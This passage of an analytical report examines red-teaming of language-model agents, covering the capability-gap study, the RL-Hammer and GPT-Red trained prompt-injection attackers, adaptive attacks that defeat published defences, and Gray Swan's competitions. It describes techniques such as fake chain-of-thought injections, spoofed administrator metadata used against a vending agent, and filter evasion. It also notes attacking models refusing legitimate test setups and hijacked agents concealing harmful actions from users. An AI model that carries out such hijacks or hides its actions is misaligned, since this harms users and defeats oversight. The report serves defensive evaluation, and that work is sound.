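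Attack success fell quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker. The curve fitted to Qwen2.5 targets also predicted the results on closed reasoning models fairly well, though it wasn't fitted to those results. This extension to closed models deserves less trust than the other findings. The separate curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted to OpenAI's o3 explained only 29% of the variation in ASR, compared with 82% for Qwen2.5-32B. The exam scores also may not be comparable. The open models answered without writing out their reasoning first. The closed models' scores came from an outside testing firm or the developers' own documents, and those tests may well have allowed reasoning. If so, part of the measured capability gap comes from the difference in test conditions.

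Attack skill also correlated more strongly with scores in subjects such as psychology, philosophy and health than with scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers rely on persuasion, but note that the correlation doesn't establish a cause and that multiple-choice questions don't measure persuasiveness directly. The correlations were high for every subject because stronger models do better at nearly everything, so a tester choosing between two attacking models could use the psychology score as a tiebreaker at most.

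The attack method also mattered. TAP did best overall and kept working at wider capability gaps than the other methods. The choice of judge mattered much less than earlier researchers had assumed. A better judge helped pick the most promising of the 25 tries, but it didn't change how often at least one of them worked. A tester who can check every try afterwards can therefore use a cheaper judge.

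### The forecast for human testers

Panfilov and colleagues also used their curve to predict how well human red-teamers will do against future models. They fixed the human's MMLU-Pro score at 0.898 and used a median line across the targets ($k = 1.73$, $b = -0.79$), excluding the Llama-2 models and Llama-3-8B, which fitted badly. They predict that human success will keep falling as models overtake the human score.

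The paper's own table of fits for individual targets suggests a much higher level of success. After the same exclusions it lists 23 targets, of which 19 have a positive $b$, and the medians are $k = 1.45$ and $b = 1.23$. The two sets of numbers give these predictions for a human at 0.898:

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | ASR from the forecast line | ASR from the medians of the individual fits |
|---|---|---|
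| 0.898 | 31% | 77% |
| 0.95 | 11% | 53% |
| 0.98 | 2% | 22% |

Panfilov and colleagues don't explain the difference. The success rate falls in both columns, but the gap between 11% and 53% would matter a lot to a company deciding whether to keep paying human testers.

The steepness of the fall also depends on the choice of scale. When Panfilov and colleagues defined the gap as the logarithm of the ratio between the two scores, it fitted the existing data marginally better than the logit scale did. On the log-ratio scale, no model can get far ahead of a human at 0.898, since even a perfect score gives a lead of only $\log(1/0.898) \approx 0.11$. With double the slope of the forecast line, human success against a perfect model would drop only from 31% to 24%. Panfilov and colleagues prefer the logit scale because they expect it to work better as models' exam scores approach the maximum. That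 seems reasonable, but the study's data can't be used to test it because no attacker scored above 0.62.

The weakest assumption is that a fixed exam score can represent a human tester's ability. People learn on the job and share what they find. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a human who discovers an exploit will try it on other harmful requests, whereas their automated attacks start over with each request. The government red-teamers who attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet could also work on the actual target, an advantage that no exam score reflects. Human testers can also use models, and those who do become more capable as the models improve.

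In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, whose firm Dreadnode builds automated red-teaming tools, said that skilled humans still outperform his system at long chains of reasoning, new kinds of exploit and attack surfaces with little history. His team had run no formal comparison, but he has little reason to overstate how well humans do against his own system.

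### From harmful answers to hijacked agents

Hijacking an agent takes a different skill from jailbreaking a chatbot. *Learning to Inject* points out that attacks on chatbots push a model towards general compliance, while an injection has to produce a particular tool call with the correct details. A multi-turn method like Crescendo has no obvious counterpart when the attacker can plant only one piece of text. Nobody seems to have checked whether a model's psychology scores predict its skill at injection.

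A curve that only falls also can't fit Zhu and Yang's finding that attack success rose and then fell as their Qwen agents grew larger.

Even for chatbots, safety training can outweigh the capability gap between attacker and target. Llama-3-8B and all three sizes of Llama-2 were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted. According to the fits for individual models, an equally capable attacker would succeed in about 2% of cases against Llama-2-7B and 94% against Qwen2.5-72B. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 was protected by its tendency to refuse even harmless requests, and that Llama-3-8B had probably been trained to resist attacks. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. Current agents also differ widely in robustness. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts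 in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the attacking models had been trained to attack other models. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may fail if training can turn a weak model into a strong attacker.

### RL-Hammer

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, October 2025) describes RL-Hammer, a method that trains Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with rewards. Llama-3.1-8B is the model that scored 0.41 in the capability-gap study.

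For each attacker's goal, the generator writes eight attacks. Each goes into the output of a tool that the target agent reads, and a program checks whether the agent then makes the intended tool call with the right details. Success earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 and failure earns 0. The training algorithm compares each attack with the other seven through its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

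and makes texts with a positive advantage more likely. If two of the eight succeed, the successes get an advantage of about 1.7 and the failures about −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the generator learns nothing. Against well-defended targets this happened almost all the time, and plain training left the success rate near zero.

Wen and colleagues solved this by having the generator attack an easy target and the hard one together, with partial reward for beating only one. Ideas that work on the easy target occasionally work on the hard one too, which gives the generator some successes to learn from. Training on an easy target first and switching later didn't work for them because the generator had become too specialised. Yin and colleagues later had more success with training in stages.

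The main tests used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the agent has just two tools, the one its user needs and the one the attacker wants it to use. ASR is the share of 100 test cases:

| Target | Untrained Llama attacker | Attacker trained against this target | Attacker trained against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 92% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 72% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 92% | 56% |
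| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 77% | 38% |

The paper's text reports at least 80% on every target, but its own figures for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are lower. The 72% on GPT-5 also took the extra step of training the generator against GPT-5-mini at the same time.

An agent is easier to attack when it has only two tools. In AgentDojo, where the agent has the full set of tools for its work environment, RL-Hammer's attacks succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates understate how well the attacks worked, because GPT-4o completed only 63% of the attacker's tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 40%, when they received them as ordinary user requests.

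### Practice in place of capability

The capability gap would have suggested that the attacker had little chance of success. For an illustrative target with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.85, the two sets of numbers behind the human forecast give an attacker scoring 0.41 a success rate of about 1% or 14%. The untrained Llama model had similarly low success against commercial agents. Training made it better at attacking agents, but there is no reason to think it would have raised its MMLU-Pro score.

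Wen and colleagues trained RL-Hammer not only for hijacking but also to elicit harmful answers, the task that Panfilov and colleagues tested. It succeeded in 99% of cases against GPT-4o and 97% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jailbreak-R1, an earlier trained attacker, succeeded in 47% and 3% of cases against the same models, with ten attempts per case. So the capability gap applies to attackers that have not been trained specifically for the task, and it does not limit what a small model can learn to do.

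Training the attacker requires many queries to the target. Wen and colleagues don't state a total, but 310 training goals, eight attacks per goal and 40 passes through the data come to 99,200 attacks on each main target. That is about three times the number of agent runs used for Zhu and Yang's generator, although the simpler InjecAgent cases probably run faster. Panfilov and colleagues' attackers had 25 tries at each case with each method. Wen and colleagues warn that a provider may notice so many hostile queries and ban the account.

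The only feedback the trainer needs is whether the injected action happened. *Learning to Inject* notes that an attacker can sometimes observe this, for instance when a stolen file arrives in their inbox. The paper's generator, which has just 1.5 billion parameters, also learns from whether the agent finished the user's task. A company testing its own agent has that information, but someone attacking another party's agent rarely does.

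A trained attacker may also fail against models it wasn't trained on. The generator trained on GPT-5-mini succeeded against it in 92% of cases but never against GPT-5, although both models come from the same developer. By contrast, an attacker trained on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, a Llama model hardened against prompt injection, succeeded in 99% of cases against the 70-billion-parameter version. A tester who trains an attacker on a substitute therefore can't tell how well it will work on the real product without trying it there.

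Wen and colleagues found that each generator tended to settle on a single pattern and wrap it around whatever the attacker wanted done. When they rewarded variety, the generator changed capitalization or added irrelevant questions but kept the same underlying attack. One pattern is enough to prove that a weakness exists, but a developer who wants a list of things to fix would need several separately trained generators or another method. Filters gave little protection. After the generator had extra training to get past a language-model judge, none of the four detectors in the study caught its attacks, and the attack success rate was still 97%.

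### Later work on agents

No study appears to have repeated the capability-gap measurements for hijacked agents across many attackers and targets. The closest evidence is Hofer and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini as attackers. It agrees with the finding that stronger models attack better, but two attackers are too few to show the shape of the curve.

Researchers have rerun RL-Hammer several times in 2026, mostly to test defences against a strong attack. *Heads of Security* (2026) trained it against GPT-5.6-Luna and other targets, using 1,240 steps of 80 attacks each, again a total of 99,200 attacks. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a new attacker for every target and kept the weaker second target to help the attacker learn.

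RL-Hammer is no longer the obvious choice among trained attackers. *PISmith* (2026) introduced a competitor that also uses reinforcement learning, and *PIPETTE* (2026) ran both on 560 task pairs from AgentDyn, a benchmark of multi-step agent tasks. During training, RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on a smaller share of the pairs than its competitor did. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested both attackers against a GPT-4o-mini agent behind various defences. They did better against nearly every defence with their published training schedules than with a budget matched to AutoDojo's, but AutoDojo's own attack was still the strongest against eight defences. A tester with a limited budget therefore can't assume that training an attack generator is the best way to use it.

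Good feedback can make up for some of the attacking model's weaknesses. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, asked the agent that had just resisted an attack why the attack had failed. Its diagnosis was more useful than a separate critic's because it drew on what the agent had seen and its constraints. Without the agent's reasoning, later attack success fell by 6–17%. But the agent was bad at proposing the next attack, so the tester still needed a separate generator.

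### Generators that refuse

A capable model can't serve as an attacker if it refuses to write attacks. Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusal training from their attacking models before the experiment so that refusals wouldn't affect their measurements of skill. The change moved MMLU-Pro scores by at most four points, but Qwen2.5-72B lost 18 points on an instruction-following test. Their results therefore describe modified models, and an outside tester who uses the ordinary versions may do much worse.

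Earlier researchers often avoided refusals by choosing models with little safety training, such as Vicuna-13B. Vicuna-13B scored about 0.25 in the capability-gap study, so the attacking models that didn't refuse tended to be weak.

Refusals by attacking models were still a problem in 2026. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that takes a goal in plain language, chooses the attack methods, runs them and scores the results. According to Help Net Security, one operator used it to launch 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. Dheekonda said the agent sometimes refused to set up legitimate tests because its underlying model treated the operator's goal as harmful. The team therefore used Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as both attacker and judge. The team hadn't told Meta about the findings before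 publishing them, and Dheekonda hadn't checked whether later versions of Llama Scout fixed the weaknesses.

Refusals were most common on sensitive subjects such as self-harm and weapons. Tests for hijacking could meet fewer refusals, because a request to redirect an invoice payment may look more innocent, but Hofer and colleagues still saw their attacking models refuse in such tests.

Refusals can also distort the results. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) set traps for ten AI agents that carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into computer systems. The traps failed only in runs where the model's safety training stopped the penetration test from starting, and no agent refused the planted attack itself. Counting those runs as successful resistance would overstate the agents' security. Testers can make the same mistake by recording a failed attack when the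 model generating the attacks refused to write one. They need to record refusals separately from failed attacks.

An outside tester who can't get a frontier model to help with attacks can use a less restricted open model, which may be weaker, or train a small one, which can take around 100,000 queries to the target. A developer could also lend trusted testers a version of its model that doesn't refuse, but criminals would value it too, so developers have reason to be selective about who gets access. A developer can also train a dedicated attacker for its own tests, as in *GPT-Red* (2026).

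## A developer's private attacking model

GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections and keeps for internal use. OpenAI described it in July 2026, about a week after releasing GPT-5.6, which it had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports an earlier attempt, which used reinforcement learning to find attacks on the company's browser agent.

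The case gives some idea of what outside testers lack. OpenAI could start from its best model, give it close access to the targets and use a great deal of computing power. The *GPT-Red* paper tests some of these advantages separately.

### Training against many defenders

OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and its defenders learn by competing with each other. A round of training goes like this:

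1. The training program picks an ordinary task, such as a web search or a coding job, and a model to carry it out as the defender.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could have planted text, usually the result of a tool call, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it, and eventually submits a final version.
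4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something an outsider couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns no reward.
5. The defender resumes its task with the final attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the goal. The defender earns one for resisting and for finishing the user's task.
6. Both models learn from the result.

Rewarding the defender for finishing the task keeps it from learning to refuse everything.

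In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack, as Wen and colleagues' generators did. With many defenders that were robust to different attacks, it had to find each one's weaknesses. An attacker that OpenAI trained alone did well against the defender it had practised on but worse against others.

Simple attacks appeared early in self-play and stopped working as the defenders improved. More elaborate ones emerged later, including one that OpenAI calls a fake chain of thought. In this attack, the planted text imitates the reasoning a model generates as it works, so the agent treats the attacker's conclusion as its own.

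GPT-Red's final training run used roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production GPT-5 model. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the researchers had been working on the model for more than a year.

### What the attacker could see

OpenAI meant the rules to represent a realistic attacker. GPT-Red could change one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and it typically had:

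- the user's most recent message
- the original text of the tool result or file it was going to change
- a limited number of trial attacks on the defender, with feedback from judge models
- sometimes the defender's full trajectory in those trials
- often the token probabilities for the defender's response.

Most real attackers wouldn't see the user's message or the token probabilities. The probabilities are valuable because they can reveal near misses. If the defender ignores an attack that it was almost as likely to obey, its visible behaviour is the same as if the attack had no chance of working. An attacker that sees the probabilities can tell these cases apart, and can see that a small change to the near miss might be enough.

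Of the access levels set out earlier, GPT-Red had query access, often with traces and probabilities, but it couldn't see the defender's weights. The paper doesn't measure how much each kind of information contributed, so it offers little guidance to a company deciding whether to show testers its agent's tool calls.

GPT-Red also had a terminal, where it could write programs that ran many trials at once. In one example, it tested five versions of an attack five times each. Four versions worked every time and the fifth worked once. An outside tester with a tight usage limit could hardly spare 25 queries to compare wordings.

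### What queries add and what training adds

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with other attackers on an internal copy of scenarios from a 2025 public competition. The target was an agent built on GPT-5.1. OpenAI removed the attacks that human entrants had written and had the models write new ones.

GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers when it wrote a single attack with no access to the target, and much better when it could query the target and revise its attack. GPT-Red, which could also query the target, did best, succeeding in 84% of scenarios compared with 13% for the humans, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* announcement.

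The improvement in GPT-5.5 came entirely from access, because the model stayed the same. But queries give an attacker both more attempts and the chance to learn from them. A separate experiment in the paper separates these effects. An OpenAI model without refusal training attacked a GPT-5-series model, making either $N$ independent attempts or $N$ sequential attempts with the results of earlier attempts visible. A case counted as a success if any attempt worked. More attempts helped in both conditions, but at the same $N$ the attacker did better when it could see its earlier results, especially when $N$ was large.

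The attacks in that experiment were direct prompt injections, which an attacker types to the model instead of planting in content that an agent reads, so the size of the benefit may differ for agents. The result is still a good reason to let outside testers see the target's responses as they work. Zhu and Yang's generator could have learned from a batch of planted texts that the company ran and scored on its own, but a tester who revises each attack based on the last one's result would lose much of the benefit if the company ran the attacks in batches.

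GPT-Red tended to make more trial attacks than GPT-5.5, but it succeeded more often even with the same number, so access can't explain its whole lead. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from GPT-Red's training. Some may also come from refusals, because the GPT-5.5 in this comparison seems to have been the ordinary model, which may have refused to write some of the attacks.

In the headline comparison, GPT-Red could always query the target. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how well it would do if it had to write a single attack without querying the target first. A tester who can borrow a strong attacking model but can't practise on the product would have to work this way.

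The human figure also needs care, because it isn't clear how many human attempts lie behind each scenario, and the entrants worked under competition rules without GPT-Red's tools. The paper warns that the result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may find scenarios or types of attack that it doesn't find.

### Other targets

In one early training run, the attacker faced nine fixed defenders. OpenAI replayed the attacks that had worked on each defender against the other eight, where they often failed. The paper treats this as a good sign because it means the attacker was tailoring its attacks to each target. The result is less welcome for outsiders who practise on a substitute, because attacks that worked on one defender often failed on others even though all nine were apparently OpenAI models.

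When OpenAI replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training against a range of GPT versions, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. This fits CAISI's finding that attacks transfer more easily from robust models to weaker ones than the other way around.

OpenAI also had GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 attack Codex CLI, its command-line coding agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini. Each attacker was run three times on ten data-theft tasks that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. It could choose the order of the tasks and apply what it learned from one to the next. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

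Ten tasks are a small sample, but the pattern should worry anyone who tests with an ordinary commercial model. Such a tester would find the easy weaknesses about as quickly as OpenAI's private attacker and then stop finding any, which looks much like having found every weakness.

The most realistic test involved Vendy, an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Andon Labs, which studies how agents cope with real jobs, built Vendy to talk to customers on Slack, track stock, set prices and place orders. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a close simulation in which it could send messages and watch the tool calls. GPT-Red practised there, then attacked the real agent. It got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to the $0.50 minimum, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

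The attack in the paper used fake metadata to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. Better training might make the model less likely to act on such messages, but checking the sender's identity in ordinary software seems a more reliable fix. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and announced that new safeguards were being tested.

Outside testers could ask for this arrangement, in which the operator provides a faithful simulation, the testers practise on it as much as they need, and only the finished attack affects real stock and customers. However, Vendy is a single agent with three goals, and a simulation that differed from the product in an important way could make the product seem more or less vulnerable than it is.

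Vendy may also be the only target outside the GPT family, since the paper doesn't say which model runs it. The other reported targets were OpenAI models, and both attackers, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red, came from the same family. Comparing the two attackers is therefore a fair test of GPT-Red's training, but it doesn't show whether sharing a family with the target affects an attacker's success. To separate the effects of training and family, OpenAI would have to run GPT-Red against another developer's models, or someone would have to give another developer's model equivalent training and run it against GPT-5.1.

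### Why an attack has to fit the defence

Like GPT-Red, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) supports the case for letting attackers adapt. It tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Nasr later worked on GPT-Red.

Nasr and colleagues thought the original tests were too easy. Researchers usually test a new defence against a fixed set of old attacks, or against a general-purpose attack program not adapted to it. Nasr and colleagues instead used iterative attacks, in which the attacker proposes candidates, scores them against the defended model, keeps the promising ones and uses the results to produce the next batch.

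The researchers used four versions of the attack. The first adjusts the text using the model's internal gradients, which requires white-box access, and they found it unreliable. The second trains an attack generator by reinforcement learning. In the third, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most successful attacks. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they picked the method they thought most likely to work and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power.

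The results for defences against prompt injection include these, all from the rewriting method:

| Defence | How it works | ASR with adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the outside content so that the model doesn't take instructions from it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside content | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
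| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filters that flag suspicious text | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Another such filter | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks, by contrast, had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported 2%, which looked nearly as reassuring as TrajGuard's 0.0%. The figures for adapted attacks are apparently the shares of test cases in which the search found a working attack. Nasr and colleagues warn against using them to rank the defences, because the tests differed between defences.

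MELON's two attack success rates are the most useful figures for deciding what to tell outside testers. MELON first runs the agent normally and records its tool calls. It then runs the agent again, replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If a tool call from the first run appears again, the outside content probably caused it, since a summary wouldn't need it. An attacker that knew nothing about this check still succeeded in 76% of cases. When the attacker knew the design, it soon found text that triggered tool calls only in the normal run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

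So a description of the safeguard, which takes a company almost no effort to provide, was worth 19 points. A defence that depends on attackers not knowing how it works is fragile anyway, so fear of a leak is a weak reason to withhold the description. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human red-teamers the details of every defence in the system. In the tests of filters, the attacker also had each filter's confidence score, which an ordinary user wouldn't, so those results show what a well-informed tester can do rather than a typical criminal.

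On a selected subset of defences and scenarios, the human participants together broke every case, while the search program broke 69%. In OpenAI's result nine months later, GPT-Red beat humans by 84% to 13%. Both results could be right, because GPT-Red may easily beat a typical entrant without beating the best of 500. The large group got credit for a case if any one member succeeded, and OpenAI's 13% may well be based on a stricter count. The two tests also had different targets, and the search program used a model that hadn't been trained as an attacker.

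### The gains in GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then reran the competition scenarios with GPT-Red attacking each recent model. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each release and was below 4% against GPT-5.6. OpenAI had also used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train some of the intermediate models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

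It is tempting to set the 4% beside the 84% for GPT-5.1, but the two figures measure different things. The 84% is a share of scenarios, while the figure for GPT-5.6 is an average over attempts. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance, 25 attempts would succeed at least once in

$$1 - 0.96^{25} \approx 64\%$$

of scenarios. As in CAISI's repeated attempts, the successes are probably concentrated in particular cases, so the real figure is likely to be lower, but the average can't tell us by how much.

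Other tests of GPT-5.6 gave very different numbers:

- The original human attacks from the competition all failed, once OpenAI had corrected one grading error.
- GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded about 0.05% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that an August update to OpenAI's safety documentation reported higher rates when the attacks arrived through tools and outside content.
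- Of some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, fewer than 23% worked, compared with more than 90% against GPT-5, according to MIT Technology Review.
- On the sets of attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted somewhere between just over 50% and 89% of the time. These sets were hard by design. For one of them, OpenAI trained on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested on the stronger half. Errors in the grading also keep any model from a perfect score on some of these tests.

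A company could truthfully quote any of these results. None of the human attacks, which were a fixed set, got through, but a few got through from GPT-Red, which could adapt to the model it was attacking. Nasr and colleagues would predict this difference.

The gains seem real. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities were unaffected and that it tested whether the model had started refusing legitimate requests, so the gains probably don't come from greater caution. But OpenAI made all these measurements itself, and outsiders can't repeat the ones that depend on GPT-Red.

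The tests also left out system-level safeguards, such as those a finished product might put around the model. OpenAI points out that this makes the success rates higher than a real attacker would achieve. Leaving the safeguards out is sensible for a tester who wants to know about the model alone, but it means the 4% isn't an estimate for any deployed agent.

The order of training, however, may have lowered GPT-Red's score. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In the repeated exercise, GPT-Red could still revise its wording after each query, but it had not trained against GPT-5.6. Yin and colleagues' small Qwen model went from useless to effective against GPT-5.6-Luna through training that included Luna itself. Luna is a different version of GPT-5.6 and the tests aren't the same, so this doesn't refute OpenAI's figure, but it does suggest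 that a new GPT-Red trained against GPT-5.6 could do considerably better than 4%. OpenAI seems to expect as much, since it plans to use each more robust model to train a stronger attacker.

### What is left for outsiders

OpenAI isn't going to release GPT-Red. It says keeping the model separate from its products prevents hostile users from getting the skills GPT-Red learned in training. OpenAI also doesn't appear to have lent the model to any outside tester since July.

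OpenAI does share another specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. CyberScoop reports that organisations in Daybreak Red, a programme for advanced security testing, get access to it under close monitoring. According to OpenAI, approved partners can use Daybreak's models in their own security products and in work for their customers. GPT-5.6-Cyber specialises in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, which isn't the same as writing text that hijacks an agent. It is less likely than an ordinary model to refuse security work, so it might be better at generating such text, but that would need testing. The programme shows that OpenAI is prepared to let outsiders use a risky model under supervision, so keeping GPT-Red entirely in-house is a decision about that model rather than a general rule.

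Building a copy of GPT-Red would be expensive. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of its creators, told MIT Technology Review that training such an attacker is "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do". He is probably right if the goal is to match GPT-Red across many kinds of task. The small trained attackers in the previous sections suggest that training one for a single target is easier, provided that the tester can make enough queries.

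That makes access the more practical request. In OpenAI's comparison, a general-purpose model improved a great deal once it could query the target, even without special training. A company can grant those queries without handing over anything as dangerous as GPT-Red. Query access will probably fall short on harder attacks, since GPT-5.5 also had it in the data-theft tasks and still got stuck on the harder ones.

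Outside testers would still have work to do even if OpenAI's attacking model, GPT-Red, were perfect at what it was trained to do. OpenAI decides which tasks it practises on, where it may plant text, what it should try to achieve and which attacks count as valid. This training doesn't cover attacks that need two planted texts or that start from a tool nobody thought to include. If the same people design the training scenarios and the defences, they can easily overlook the same attack in both.

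Some of GPT-Red's gaps are known. It has had less practice with images and with attacks that unfold over a conversation, and MIT Technology Review notes that human attackers would have few problems with such conversational attacks. OpenAI says people still find attacks that GPT-Red misses. It is harder to say whether GPT-Red has further blind spots because it grew out of GPT-5.5. A model might miss a weakness it shares with its target, or it might find that weakness faster because the two reason alike. OpenAI's experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, for the same reason that they provide no evidence about model family.

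OpenAI presented the fake chain of thought as GPT-Red's discovery. After the *MIT Technology Review* article appeared, researchers with no connection to OpenAI said they had come up with a very similar attack at around the same time. It was part of a winning entry in a contest OpenAI launched in August 2025, in which teams looked for flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model OpenAI had made freely available. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found the attack first, and has added an acknowledgement to its paper. Whoever was first, a small outside team with an open model reached the same idea as OpenAI's well-funded attacker.

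OpenAI already gives GPT-Red attacks that people have found and asks it for every variation. It could also run GPT-Red for independent testers without giving them the model. The testers would choose the scenarios, the goals and the places where text might enter, and OpenAI would return the resulting trajectories. The testers would still have to trust that OpenAI had run its best attacker at full strength.

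## Public competitions against unnamed agents

In a public competition, outsiders write the attacks, while the organiser decides which agents they face and how much they can see. Two large competitions have run on the Arena, a website where the security company Gray Swan pays people to break AI systems. Both hid the models' names, so entrants didn't know which model family they were attacking.

### The 2025 competition

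*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first of these competitions, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents based on 22 models from eight developers, and over 60,000 attempts succeeded. Each of the 44 scenarios had its own tools and rules, and the entrant had to make the agent break a particular rule. One agent was a medical clerk that had access to 100 patients' records but was allowed to open only the current user's. Another sold insulin under a legal price cap.

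Entrants could type an attack to the agent or plant it in content the agent would read, such as a log entry. Planted attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and typed ones in 5.7%. For forbidden actions, the gap was wider, at 36.8% and 4.2%. One of the four categories of harm had no planted attacks, so the two rates come from different sets of scenarios and aren't fully comparable. Still, a gap that large suggests that the agents were much worse at resisting planted attacks than typed ones.

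These rates are per session. Across both routes, 12.7% of sessions but only about 3.4% of attempts ended in a violation, presumably because a session could include several attempts.

The finding that most agents fail within 10 to 100 queries comes from a later step, in which Zou and colleagues replayed a selection of 4,700 successful attacks against 19 models. With one attack per scenario, models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten the figure approached 100% for most models. All of these attacks had already worked in the competition, often against the same model, so a newcomer would probably need more than ten tries. The selection averages about 107 attacks per scenario, so 100 queries use nearly all of them. The replays also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which no entrant had practised on.

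One common type of attack, the "fake chain of thought", imitated the model's own reasoning. OpenAI and an outside team have since disagreed about who found it first, but competitors were using at least a simple form of it in spring 2025, before the contest that the outside team entered.

### A second condition for success

Gray Swan published the results of the other competition, which covered only indirect injection, in March 2026. CAISI helped to analyse it, and OpenAI later rebuilt the competition's scenarios to test GPT-Red, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts over three weeks, against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agents included email assistants, shopping bots, smart-home controllers, and agents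 that write code or operate a computer through its screen. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded.

An attack succeeded only if it made the agent carry out the harmful action and kept the user from noticing. A program checked the action by comparing the agent's tool call, command or click with the one the attacker wanted. A language model then scored the visible answer on one to three criteria, such as whether it showed any awareness of the planted instructions or gave the user a convincing false reason for what the agent had done. To make this judge harder to fool, Gray Swan removed the planted text from the transcript before the judge read it.

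ASR per attempt ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since an attack had to pass both tests, the rate is a product:

$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{harmful action}) \times P(\text{answer passes} \mid \text{harmful action}).$$

Gray Swan published the second factor for several models, and dividing by it gives a rough figure for how often each agent did the harmful thing at all:

| Target | ASR per attempt | Harmful actions where the answer also passed | Attempts that led to the harmful action |
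|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 53% | about 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | about 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | about 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | about 2.1% |

Opus looks more than twice as hard to attack as Haiku when measured by ASR, but the gap is much smaller in the last column. A good part of Opus's lead came from answers that failed the second test, presumably often because they revealed the attack to the user. Such a warning is valuable when the user can still cancel an order, but it helps less once a stolen file has been sent out. The last column is therefore more useful to a deployer who worries mainly about irreversible actions.

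Entrants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 scenarios that remained after four pilot scenarios were excluded, and broke Opus in 13 of them. Opus's failure rate was 0.5% by attempt but 35% by scenario.

### What the entrants could see

For each attempt, an entrant chose a scenario and an unnamed model, then wrote text to fill a marked gap in something the agent was about to read, such as a product review. The entrant had:

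- the whole prepared conversation, including the agent's instructions and the user's request
- the exact action that the agent had to take
- a partial view of the agent's tools
- the agent's live response to each attempt, with the judges' scores.

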